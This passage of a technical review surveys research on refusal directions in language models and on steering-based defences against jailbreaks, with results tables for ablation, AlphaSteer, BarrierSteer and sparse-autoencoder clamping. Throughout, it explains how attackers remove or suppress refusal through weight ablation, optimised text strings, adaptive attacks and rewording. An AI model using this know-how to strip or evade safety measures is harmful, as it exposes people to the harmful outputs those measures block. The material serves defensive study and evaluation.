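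They proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite.) With this condition added, the search still found several directions that removed refusals far more often than random vectors did, though each additional direction was less effective.

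In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these independent directions together removed more refusal, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means taken from different layers brought no such gain. This is the paper's best evidence against exclusivity, because the independent directions seem to contribute separately. It also shows that the difference in means is a good estimate, since it took four independent directions to do better. The search may have missed mechanisms that work differently, because every direction was trained towards the same target answers, which came from steering with the difference in means.

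Other papers have also found that ablating several directions can remove more refusal than ablating one, including *SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2025) and *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026).

### Refusal as an affine function

Ablation sets the component along the refusal direction to zero, which makes sense only if zero means "no refusal". In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argued that it often doesn't. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, so it need not be zero at the origin. If refusal is affine in the activations, an edit needs a reference point as well as a direction.

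Take the earlier example, with averages of (3, 5) for harmful prompts and (0, 1) for harmless ones. Along the unit direction (0.6, 0.8), the harmful average has a component of 5.8 and the harmless average 0.8. Ablation sets every prompt to 0, a value below that of an ordinary harmless prompt. The affine edit sets the component to

0.8 + 5α

so α = 0 gives the harmless average and α = 1 the harmful one. In vector form, with r⁺ and r⁻ for the two averages and r for their difference, the edit is

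v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(r⁻) + αr

where proj takes the part of a vector that lies along r. This is the clamp described earlier, with the value chosen from data.

Marshall and colleagues tested the affine edit on ten open models. With plain addition, whether Llama 3 8B refused still depended on the prompt. The affine edit made the model treat harmful and harmless prompts much more alike, and it gave nearly complete control when α was slightly below 0 or slightly above 1. For some other models, no method gave full control. The methods differed most on a recurrent model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using a transformer's attention. Plain ablation made it produce nonsense, while the affine edit left it coherent.

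These experiments still use one direction, so they aren't evidence against a single direction controlling refusal. They do affect how to interpret a failed ablation. A model may break down when its refusal component is set to zero because zero is an unnatural value for that component, even if the direction is right.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues could not say whether their direction represented refusal or the harm that leads to it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of two signals. One is easiest to read at the last token of the user's instruction, and the other slightly later, after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

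One study separated harmfulness from refusal by examining harmful prompts that a model accepted and harmless prompts that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the model's activations for the accepted harmful prompts resembled those for other harmful prompts, and its activations for the refused harmless prompts resembled those for other harmless ones. After the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, the activations clustered instead by whether the model was going to refuse. The difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1.

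Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone don't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a prompt could cause harm, to which it could answer "Certainly" or "No". The model answered "No" for a request about baking a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction didn't change it.

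That half of the experiment is ambiguous, because a refusal might also begin with "No". In the other half, the request is harmful and the correct answer is "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues report that adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", which taken literally means that the request is safe. This suggests that the refusal direction pushes the model towards refusing words without changing its assessment of harm.

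Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal would explain how some jailbreaks work. Zhao and colleagues found jailbreak prompts that suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. The harmfulness signal could then be used to detect these prompts. On Qwen2, a detector based on it classified 75% of persuasion-style jailbreaks correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content.

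Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal overlaps with moral judgement more in some models than in others. In OLMo-3, swapping parts of the activations between matched requests showed that refusal depended mainly on a narrow harm signal, and much less on the wider moral information the model used to judge right and wrong. Ablating refusal left OLMo's moral judgement about as accurate as before. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal drew on moral information more broadly, and ablating it lowered accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60.4%. Random edits of the same size barely changed that score. An attacker may therefore be able to remove refusal cleanly from some models, but in others removing it can also damage abilities the attacker might want to keep.

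### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not dangerous, such as questions with missing information or tasks they cannot perform. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, using at least 32 prompts of each kind. Pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

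They then steered three models with each direction in turn, and separately ablated each one. The ranges below cover the 11 directions.

| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused when steered | 92–100% | 65–100% | 50–97% |
| Harmless prompts refused when steered | 93–100% | 70–100% | 47–100% |
| Refusals removed by ablating one direction | 0–14.1% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.9–73.5% |
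| Refusals removed by ablating a mixed direction | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

Joad and colleagues found that steering had nearly the same effect whichever direction they used. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which accounts for the low figures on Llama and Qwen. At these strengths most directions made the model refuse almost everything, which left little room for the directions to differ. But they report the same trade-off at lower strengths, with refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rising together as steering increased.

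The directions differed much more under ablation. Removing the direction for one kind of refusal usually left most refusals in place, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped most of them. The mixture probably averages out what is particular to each kind and keeps what they share, as the diagonal does in the toy model. The weak results for single directions call for some caution. According to the paper's text, ablating the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, but in the results table, ablating it removed only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals on a pool of mixed prompts. The earlier ablation experiments also found much larger effects.

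The team split the activations into sparse autoencoder features and found a small set that was active across many kinds of refusal and a larger set of features that were each specific to one or a few kinds. The features in the larger set seem to affect how the model refuses. For example, steering with one direction produced warnings about harm, while steering with another produced short expressions of confusion.

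*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) isolated this effect on wording. When asked to reveal its instructions, Gemma 2 9B normally refuses by talking about itself as a language model. When the researchers added the direction computed from harmful prompts, the model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same size, these words appeared 1.13 to 2.16 times per 100 tokens.

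They also switched off autoencoder features associated with each kind of refusal. Switching off the harm features lowered refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 55% and left refusals to reveal instructions at 100%. Switching off the features for questions about the model itself lowered refusals of those questions to 35%, but evasive answers mostly replaced the refusals, so the model revealed little more. These tests used only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind.

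The refusal direction can also vary with the language of the prompt. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the Belarusian refusal direction closely matched the English one, while the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it and had almost no effect on English prompts. The Bashkir signal peaked in later layers, so comparing Bashkir and English at a single layer exaggerates the difference. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) reports that refusal directions transfer well between several major languages, but that refusals of text in altered scripts can depend on something these directions do not capture.

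### Whether a steering vector represents a concept

Most of this research assumes that directions correspond to concepts, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. In one common version, a larger component along a direction means more of its concept, and adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both parts. He trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer the model towards a separate task, but adding them together steers it towards an unrelated third task.

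This can happen because the layers that read the residual stream are nonlinear, so they can process the activations quite differently when those are moved twice as far along a line. A successful steering experiment therefore shows what a vector does at the strength tested, but does not establish that the model uses that direction to represent the behaviour.

Critics could object that Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave strangely, whereas a difference in means comes from the model's ordinary activity. Hewitt replies that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are also odd, and that vectors found by optimisation often steer better. He invites critics to define "natural" precisely enough to exclude his examples. He accepts that some directions may really be linear.

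The counterexamples do not show that the refusal direction behaves unusually. Over the strengths that Joad and colleagues tested, more steering produced more refusal. In Khindkar and Povarova's experiment, concepts even seemed to combine, since adding a harm direction to a refusal about the model's instructions produced a refusal that mentioned harm. But neither result guarantees the same behaviour at untested strengths, or when a developer adds a refusal vector and an honesty vector at once, so those cases need their own tests.

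In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested 950 concepts in a small Gemma model and found that steering vectors almost never contained the autoencoder features for the concept they were meant to represent. This is another reason not to infer what a vector represents from how it steers the model. Refusal may be an unusually favourable case, because Joad and colleagues could closely reconstruct their refusal directions from refusal features.

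### Consequences for attack and defence

If one direction mainly controls refusal, an attacker with the weights can remove it as easily as a defender can strengthen it. The evidence largely supports this for ordinary safety refusals in small and medium-sized open models. Other directions do not give the defender an easy way to refuse only harmful requests, since over-refusal rose with all 11 directions that Joad and colleagues tried. A better estimate of the direction can help somewhat. Models steered with Wollschläger and colleagues' optimised direction refused more harmful requests than models steered with the difference in means, at the same level of over-refusal.

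Extra directions are a problem for defences that protect or monitor only one. Suppose a defender holds x at 2 in the toy model and monitors it. An attacker who lowers y from 2 to 0 brings the total down to 2, and the model complies while x looks normal. Real attackers may not need access to the weights to do this. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised strings of text to suppress one of their independent directions, and the strings made the model comply 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did. A developer who shows that ablating the original difference-in-means direction no longer works has ruled out one attack but still has to search the defended model for other directions.

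Having several refusal directions could also help a defender if any one of them were enough to keep the model refusing after the others were removed, as in the toy model with the lower threshold. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on more varied refusals can spread refusal over more dimensions and weaken attacks that ablate a single vector, which suggests that developers may be able to move models toward this kind of redundancy. An attacker with the weights can respond by ablating more directions, but risks doing more damage to the model.

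## Steering refusal against jailbreak prompts

An attacker who can only send text cannot delete the refusal direction, but some prompts can reduce the activations' component along it. Arditi and colleagues observed this with one nonsense string on one small model. If most jailbreaks work the same way, a defender can respond by raising the component again while the model runs.

### Restoring the refusal component

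Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, tested whether jailbreaks move a model's activations against the refusal direction, using four kinds of attack on three chat models. One optimised a string of text using the model's gradients, another had a second language model repeatedly rewrite the request, a third evolved prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the last used handwritten templates. For each attack, the researchers took the harmful requests on which it succeeded and measured how it had shifted the average activation. In all but the earliest layers, the shift was much closer to the opposite of the refusal direction than chance would explain.

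That alignment doesn't prove that the lowered component causes the jailbreak. The researchers therefore ran the successful prompts again while holding the component at a fixed value:

h′ = h − (r·h)r + mr

Here m is the average component on the same requests without the attack, so this is the clamp from the table of basic edits. Yu and colleagues report that the clamp effectively disabled all four attacks without making the models' answers worse. This is good evidence that the attacks depended on lowering the component, and Yu and colleagues went on to build a training method on this finding.

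The experiment was easier than defending a live service in two ways. The attackers had found their prompts on models without the clamp, so they had no reason to look for prompts that work through other directions. Wollschläger and colleagues' strings, which suppressed a different refusal direction, suggest that such prompts exist. The researchers also knew that every prompt was harmful. Operators of a live service don't know which requests are harmful, and clamping every prompt to the harmful average would make the harmless ones look harmful too.

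### Why steering every prompt causes over-refusal

In the earlier worked example, harmful prompts had an average component of 5.8 along the refusal direction and harmless ones 0.8. Suppose the model refuses when this component is above 4, and a jailbreak lowers a harmful request's component to 1.5. Adding 3r raises it to 4.5, so the model refuses. But a harmless question about how to kill a computer process might start at 2 because of its wording. The same addition raises it to 5, so the model refuses that question too.

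Suppose refusal depends only on a prompt's component along the refusal direction r, and a jailbreak lowers a harmful request's component below that of a harmless one. Adding a fixed multiple of r to every prompt then can't make the model refuse the harmful request and answer the harmless one, whatever the steering strength, because it shifts both components equally and leaves their order unchanged. Clamping is worse because it sets both components to the same value.

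In tests on real models, the results depended heavily on steering strength. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, tried seven published kinds of jailbreak on three models. Adding a refusal vector to every prompt stopped at least 99% of the attempts on each model, but Sheng and colleagues consider this unusable in a real service because it would refuse harmless requests. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, tested a weaker intervention. They added the difference between a model's average activations on safe and unsafe answers, without scaling it up. Over-refusal rose by less than five percentage points on all four models, but the vector never cut attack success by five points or more against static attacks, or by more than eight against an adaptive one.

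Some researchers have tried to improve the steering vector, for example by subtracting the part associated with needless refusals. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, one such vector stopped about 80% of jailbreak attempts on two models but only 42% on Gemma 2 9B. It also shifted the activations of harmless prompts, because the defender adds it for every prompt. To separate a disguised harmful request from a harmless one, the defence has to use information from elsewhere in the activations. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong, which suggests that this information is often present.

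### Conditional steering

The simplest way to use it is to add the vector only when a prompt looks harmful. In conditional steering, which Lee and colleagues introduced, the defender compares the prompt's activations with a reference vector c typical of harmful prompts:

h′ = h + λr if the similarity of h to c exceeds a threshold θ; otherwise h′ = h

Harmless prompts below the threshold are not steered, so λ can be large. Sheng and colleagues compared this method with their own, AlphaSteer, explained below. The table gives the average share of jailbreak attempts stopped in tests with 100 harmful questions.

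| Model | Undefended | Conditional steering | AlphaSteer | Vector on every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 80.6% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% | 67.3% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% | 73.0% | 98.2% | 99.4% |

Conditional steering worked much better against some attacks than others, which the averages don't show. On Qwen, it stopped more than 90% of attempts for four of the seven kinds of jailbreak. For one well-known role-play prompt, it stopped only 25%, the same share as the undefended model, and on Llama it also made no difference to the rate for that prompt. Most likely, the prompt's activations never crossed the threshold, so the defence never applied the vector and a stronger one would not have helped.

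With conditional steering, the attacker can therefore look for a harmful request that stays below the threshold for steering, instead of trying to overcome the vector.

### A correction that vanishes on harmless prompts

AlphaSteer replaces the on-off switch with a matrix Δ, which computes a different correction for each activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be about zero on harmless prompts and about equal to the refusal vector on harmful ones. They build the matrix in two stages.

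They first collect activations from many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H_b and require that ΔH_b = 0. This holds if Δ acts only on directions in which these activations have no component, which together form the null space. They find these directions by taking the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ with eigenvalue zero. If P is the projection onto the null space, Δ = MP gives zero on every harmless prompt in the collection, whatever M is.

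They then choose M so that the activations of harmful prompts, H_m, map to the refusal vector. R is a matrix with that vector in every column, and M minimises

‖MPH_m − R‖ + α‖MP‖

where the second term discourages overfitting. The problem has a direct solution, so it needs no gradient training. With enough data, though, harmless activations vary at least slightly in every direction, which would leave no null space at all. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat a chosen share of the smallest eigenvalues as zero, and harmless prompts change a little instead of not at all.

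A two-coordinate example shows what the method can and can't do. Suppose all the harmless activations look like (1, 0) or (3, 0), while harmful ones have a second coordinate of about 2. The null space is the second coordinate, and a suitable matrix gives

Δ(x, y) = (y/2)r

The defence adds the whole refusal vector r to a harmful prompt's activation at (3, 2) and nothing to a harmless one at (5, 0). If a jailbreak lowers y to 0.5, the defence adds only a quarter of r. If a prompt could push y to −2, the defence would add −r and steer the model away from refusing, because a linear map reverses its output when its input is reversed. The defence can also steer the model towards refusing a harmless prompt of an unfamiliar kind. If that prompt's activation is (1, 2), the defence adds the whole vector.

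On the seven jailbreaks, AlphaSteer did nearly as well as adding the vector to every prompt, and Sheng and colleagues report that it largely preserved the models' usefulness. It did worst on harmful requests written in cipher, stopping 63% of them on Llama. All seven attacks were static. An adaptive attacker would look for a harmful prompt whose activations have little component in the directions the matrix responds to.

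### Learned safety barriers

Tran and colleagues tested their method, BarrierSteer, against an adaptive attack. BarrierSteer trains small neural networks to recognise unsafe activations and corrects any that fall on the wrong side of the learned boundary. For each activation h, a network computes a number b(h), which should be positive if the activation comes from a safe answer and negative if it comes from an unsafe one. The boundary can be curved, so it can fit the data better than a single threshold along one direction.

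To get training data, the researchers ran nine attacks on 320 harmful requests and had a classifier judge each answer. They counted every token of an unsafe answer as an unsafe example, which gave about 2.75 million labelled activations per model.

The correction comes from control theory, where engineers use barrier functions to keep a machine such as a robot within safe limits. Let u be the change in the activation since the previous token, and g the gradient of b, which points in the direction that raises b fastest. If b(h) is negative, BarrierSteer finds the smallest change to u that satisfies

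g·u + αb(h) ≥ 0

With one barrier, the solution is

h′ = h + max(0, −g·u − αb(h)) g/‖g‖²

Suppose α = 0.1, the gradient has length 1, and b(h) = −2. If the last step lowered b by 3, so that g·u = −3, the correction has length 3.2, slightly more than enough to undo the harmful step. If the last step raised b by 0.5, the condition already holds and the method changes nothing, even though the activation is still in the unsafe region.

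The rule requires activations to move towards safety, but not to reach it immediately. Tran and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of how activations change, the violation (the distance below zero) shrinks with each token to at most e^−α of its previous value. It therefore halves within about seven tokens at α = 0.1 and about 69 at α = 0.01, though actual corrections can be faster. The proof also assumes that the network has learned the right boundary. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply to activations and are not strict worst-case guarantees about the text a model produces.

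A developer can train separate barriers for different kinds of harm and combine them with

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κbₖ(h))

The combined value B is never greater than the smallest of the individual barrier values, so if B is positive, the activation satisfies every barrier. On a small Qwen model, 22.8% of answers to a varied set of prompts were harmful without steering. That share averaged 4.7% with a barrier for just one of 14 risk categories and fell to 0.9% with all 14 barriers combined. It was 2.9% when the combined barriers were linear instead of curved.

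The main results cover both static and adaptive attacks. The figures are attack success rates.

| Model | Static, undefended | Static, BarrierSteer | Adaptive, undefended | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 53.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62.0% | 24.8% |

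The results in the static columns come from 80 requests that were not in the training data, combined with the same nine attacks used to produce that data. They show that the barriers generalise to new requests, but they do not test new attacks. The adaptive attack was not used in training, and it succeeded on more than half of its attempts against Gemma, where the static success rate was zero.

The Gemma result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, and depended on the steering strength α. Tran and colleagues write that they used 0.01, but their detailed results show that the Gemma, Ministral and Llama figures come from 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73.0% of the time on Gemma (slightly more than with no defence), 61.3% on Ministral and 18.7% on Llama. They tried seven strengths on Gemma, and only 0.1 brought adaptive success below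 64%. Static success was zero at six of the seven, so a static test could not have distinguished between those six.

Stronger steering can block more attacks, but it can also make the model less useful. Doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 on Ministral lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks to 11.3%, but it also raised over-refusal from 21.0% to 68.3% and cut accuracy on grade-school maths from 62.6% to 10.3%. At the strengths in the table, BarrierSteer kept over-refusal within about four points of the undefended models, an improvement on steering every prompt strongly. Its effect on maths is less clear. The Qwen model's accuracy fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, but it fell about as far with a plain added vector and with much weaker barriers, so the cause may be how the researchers ran steered models.

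Tran and colleagues also compared BarrierSteer with SaP, an earlier defence that uses linear boundaries. On Gemma, SaP cut the success rate of static attacks from 19.5% to 8.0%, but that of adaptive attacks only from 70.0% to 67.3%. On the Llama and Qwen models, adaptive attacks succeeded slightly more often with SaP than without it. Ablating the difference between safe and unsafe activations gave the lowest adaptive success rate on Gemma, 32.0%, but reduced maths accuracy from 74.2% to 49.5%. On Llama, the same ablation raised adaptive success from 72.0% to 80.0%. None of these defences withstood adaptive attacks on every model, so a developer would need to run the adaptive test on the model it plans to deploy.

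Detection accounts for only part of BarrierSteer's advantage. The defence was substantially weaker when the researchers used the same barriers only to decide when to add or ablate a fixed direction, as conditional steering does. BarrierSteer's correction takes 2.4 milliseconds for each token it steers, compared with 190.7 for SaP.

### Training against simulated jailbreaks

BarrierSteer learned its boundaries from known attacks, and people keep inventing new ones. *Steering Beyond the Support*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a defence that needs no examples of jailbreaks. It starts from the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses, and its training alternates between two steps:

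1. The attack step finds directions that change the model's behaviour, without using labelled examples, and moves the refused activations along them to simulate what a successful jailbreak might do.
2. The defence step trains a steering function to push these simulated activations back to where the model refuses, while leaving harmless activations almost unchanged.

As the steering function improves, the attack step must find new ways around it, so the defence trains on increasingly difficult cases. On three models and six established families of jailbreak, the attack success rate was mostly below 5%. During training, the simulated activations also covered more and more of the space that real jailbreaks occupy, which may explain why the defence worked on attacks that were not in its training.

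Testing on new attacks gives better evidence of generalisation than testing on those used for training. But none of the six attack families was designed to defeat this defence, and with BarrierSteer, static attacks had even lower success rates on a model where an adaptive attack succeeded half the time. The simulation also changes activations directly, whereas a real attacker can only change them through text. Some simulated attacks may therefore be impossible to carry out, and some real prompts may change activations in ways the simulation misses.

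### Small changes in wording

An attack on a steered model can be much milder than a jailbreak. Le and Le's adaptive search, described earlier, only replaced words with synonyms, changed a few characters or substituted words that a language model predicted. The steering vectors came from four methods: the difference in means, the main direction of variation in the activations, a trained linear classifier, and a learned barrier function that adapts its correction to the input.

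After the rewording, the share of cases in which one vector on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still steered in the right direction fell from 74% to 10%, a drop of 64 percentage points. For another persona, a difference-in-means vector on the same model fell from 90% to 41%. No extraction method was consistently robust, including the one that adapts to the input. On some models the vectors worked only about half the time even before the rewording, so a small fall there does not show robustness.

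Le and Le also found that rewording could change which layer seemed best for steering. The abstract gives a shift of up to 17 positions, but the detailed results include averages as high as 20. For this test they reworded the examples used to compute the vector, which users of a finished service cannot change. Developers who choose a layer using one set of cleanly worded prompts, however, may choose poorly. Computing the vector from reworded examples restored some of its effect for two methods on medium and large models, but hardly helped the learned barrier function.

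The 64-point figure doesn't apply directly to refusal. This test only required changing a single yes-or-no token, whereas a jailbroken model has to keep complying through a whole answer. The persona vectors were also often weak. On the largest model, they changed the average probability of the intended answer by at most six percentage points for the four personas in the main results. A refusal vector strong enough to stop nearly every jailbreak in Sheng and colleagues' tests would be much harder to outweigh.

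The general problem carries over to refusal steering, because a refusal vector also acts on activations that depend on the user's wording. In some ways the test was easier to withstand than a real attack, since someone writing a jailbreak doesn't have to keep the wording close to the original. In a direct test of safety steering, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that rewording harmful requests raised the rate of harmful answers despite three published steering defences for models that read both images and text.

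### Whether text can override a vector

Supporters of steering point out that it has an advantage over safety instructions in a prompt. Instructions share the context with the user's text, so a user can tell the model to ignore them, but no prompt can delete a steering vector or change its value. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) make this argument in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, where the aim is to stop competitors from training their own models on a company's outputs. Their defence steers the model's answers to suspected copiers into styles that are hard to learn from.

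One test used a system prompt that told the model to ignore any request for jargon and to explain maths problems in plain English. When the jargon style came from an instruction, the model gave a simple explanation. When it came from a steering vector, the answer was still full of jargon. This illustrates the mechanism well, but it is one example with no success rate, and the two printed answers seem to be about different problems, one about babysitting wages and the other about buying a wallet. The test is also only indirect evidence about refusal, because it steered writing style.

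The argument assumes that the attacker cannot edit activations. An attacker who can has a much easier task. Chen, Dong and Xie (2026) showed this in *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, where they used activation edits to get harmful answers from 12 models specially trained to resist jailbreaks.

An attacker who controls only the prompt can't change the steering vector but can still affect the result. Later layers receive h + αr, where h is the activation and αr is the scaled steering vector. The user's text determines h, so a prompt can offset the vector or work through other directions. In more selective defences such as conditional steering, AlphaSteer and BarrierSteer, the activations determine whether a correction happens or how large it is, so the prompt can also influence the correction itself.

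Tran and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison with prompting, because one of their baselines put safety reminders in the system message and before the user's request. Each cell below gives the static attack success rate, followed by the adaptive rate.

| Model | Undefended | Safety reminders | Fixed vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5%, 70.0% | 12.9%, 66.0% | 19.0%, 62.0% |
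| Ministral 8B | 51.2%, 74.0% | 20.3%, 74.0% | 51.3%, 78.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1%, 72.0% | 3.2%, 2.0% | 6.5%, 70.0% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9%, 62.0% | 9.1%, 40.0% | 19.1%, 58.0% |

The reminders did better than the vector against static attacks on all four models and against the adaptive attack on three, even though an attacker can argue with a reminder but not with a vector. However, they raised over-refusal on Llama from 41.6% to 68.0% and more than halved its maths accuracy. A stronger vector would probably have stopped more attacks, but it would also have increased over-refusal. Attacks succeeded less often against BarrierSteer than against the reminders in every case, but the adaptive rates on Llama were almost the same, at 1.6% for BarrierSteer and 2.0% for the reminders. BarrierSteer's main advantage on Llama was that it refused far fewer harmless requests.

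## Clamping sparse autoencoder features to enforce refusal

Defenders can also use a sparse autoencoder to choose what to edit. If one of its features controls refusal, holding that feature at a high value should keep the model refusing, and no prompt can switch the feature off. When O'Brien and colleagues tested this on Phi-3 Mini in 2024, the clamp stopped most harmful answers, but it also made the model refuse many harmless requests and do worse at ordinary tasks.

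### From one refusal to one feature

The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features, up to 32 of which could be active on any one token. They then asked the model for a manual on making a petrol bomb and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fifty-two features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal.

A feature can be active during a refusal without causing it, so the researchers tested each of the 52 features by clamping it to a value of 12 and running the model on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a test set of harmful and harmless requests, some of them disguised. Only eight features raised refusals of harmful prompts by more than five percentage points. Feature 22373 had the largest effect, raising them from 57.5% to 97%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 5.8% to 65%. Feature 20528 had the second-largest effect, with the model refusing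 84% of harmful prompts and only 18% of harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues chose feature 22373 and tested it at two strengths, 10 as a compromise and 12 for maximum safety. They compared it with a system prompt telling the model to behave responsibly. In the multi-turn attack, a second language model starts with innocent questions and works towards a harmful one over at most ten turns, backing off when the target refuses. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous.

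| | No steering | Safety prompt | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts not refused (Wild Guard) | 41.7% | 30.5% | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| Multi-turn attack success | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
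| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| Grade-school maths accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Clamping the feature at 12 made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless Wild Guard prompts fell from 52 percentage points without steering to 28 with the clamp. Clamping feature 20528 at the same value widened the gap to 60 points and left maths accuracy at 76.9%, although the model failed to refuse 20.9% of harmful prompts. Feature 20528 would have been the better choice for many products. The safety prompt stopped slightly more multi-turn attacks than the stronger clamp, with almost no loss of ability.

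The clamping strength needed depended on the attack. Against an attack that appends an optimised string of text to the request, clamping features 22373 and 20528 together at a strength of 4 cut the success rate from 53.8% to 13.0%, and maths accuracy didn't fall. In another attack, a language model keeps rewriting the request after seeing the target's replies. Clamping feature 22373 alone at 4 lowered that attack's success rate only from 91.4% to 86.9%, and the rate didn't fall to 10.0% until the strength was raised to 12. The two tests clamped different sets of features, so their results aren't directly comparable. The rewriting attack could also react to the steered model, whereas the researchers had optimised the strings on the unsteered one.

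### Why the model gets worse

O'Brien and colleagues don't explain the loss of ability and call their observations "entirely phenomenological". Refusals don't account for the loss, as mentioned earlier. Neither does the autoencoder itself, since running it without a clamp left MMLU at 66.5% and maths at 85.7%.

Clamping a feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety, did more damage on some benchmarks than clamping the refusal feature. This suggests that the damage comes from forcing features to high values in general, not from a special link between refusal and intelligence. The steered model also picked answer C far more often than any other on MMLU, which looks more like disrupted processing than lost knowledge.

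Clamping causes over-refusal partly because it changes the activations most where the feature is least active. Suppose the refusal feature has a value of 9 on a harmful request and 0 on a harmless one. Clamping it to 12 adds 3 times the feature's direction on the harmful request and 12 times on the harmless one. The feature then has the same value on both, so later layers can no longer use it to tell them apart. They have to rely on other features, which the clamp may also have obscured.

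Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off, but its maths accuracy dropped suddenly. Clamping one feature at 2.5 raised refusals of harmful prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowered maths accuracy from 78.9% to 60.7%. Clamping it at 3 raised refusals only to 82.2%, while maths accuracy fell to 7.1%. A developer who tuned the clamp on refusal rates alone would not notice this drop in accuracy.

### Features for harm and features for refusal

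Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for features more systematically on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harm, they took features closely aligned with the refusal direction and ranked them by their estimated effect on the first word of the answer. Seven features on Gemma and ten on Llama appeared in every category, while others were specific to one or a few.

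To find out which group of features controls refusal, the researchers clamped the features in each group to negative values. Suppressing the shared features made the models comply far more often than suppressing the specific ones, even on requests from the category the specific features came from. On Llama, suppressing only the specific features had little effect.

The specific features seem to recognise harm and pass that signal to the shared features. Suppressing the specific features lowered the activation of the shared ones by 48% on Gemma and 51% on Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for much larger random sets of features. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. It also suggests that a defender should clamp the shared features, since a feature specific to violence may do little to make the model refuse a request about fraud.

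Yeo and colleagues also tried to induce refusals of harmless instructions. Multiplying the refusal features' activations had little effect, because they are zero or nearly zero on harmless prompts. Setting them to a positive value instead made both models refuse. Llama was more sensitive, and its answers quickly degenerated at higher values.

O'Brien and colleagues tried multiplying a feature's activation in Phi-3 Mini, without success. Multiplication should strengthen refusal only where the feature is already active, but multiplying feature 22373 by 100 raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 21.6% to 32.8% and left refusals of harmful ones at 90.5%. Multiplying by 500 cut MMLU accuracy to 1.8%, evidently because the feature had small values on ordinary exam questions and the multiplier made them large.

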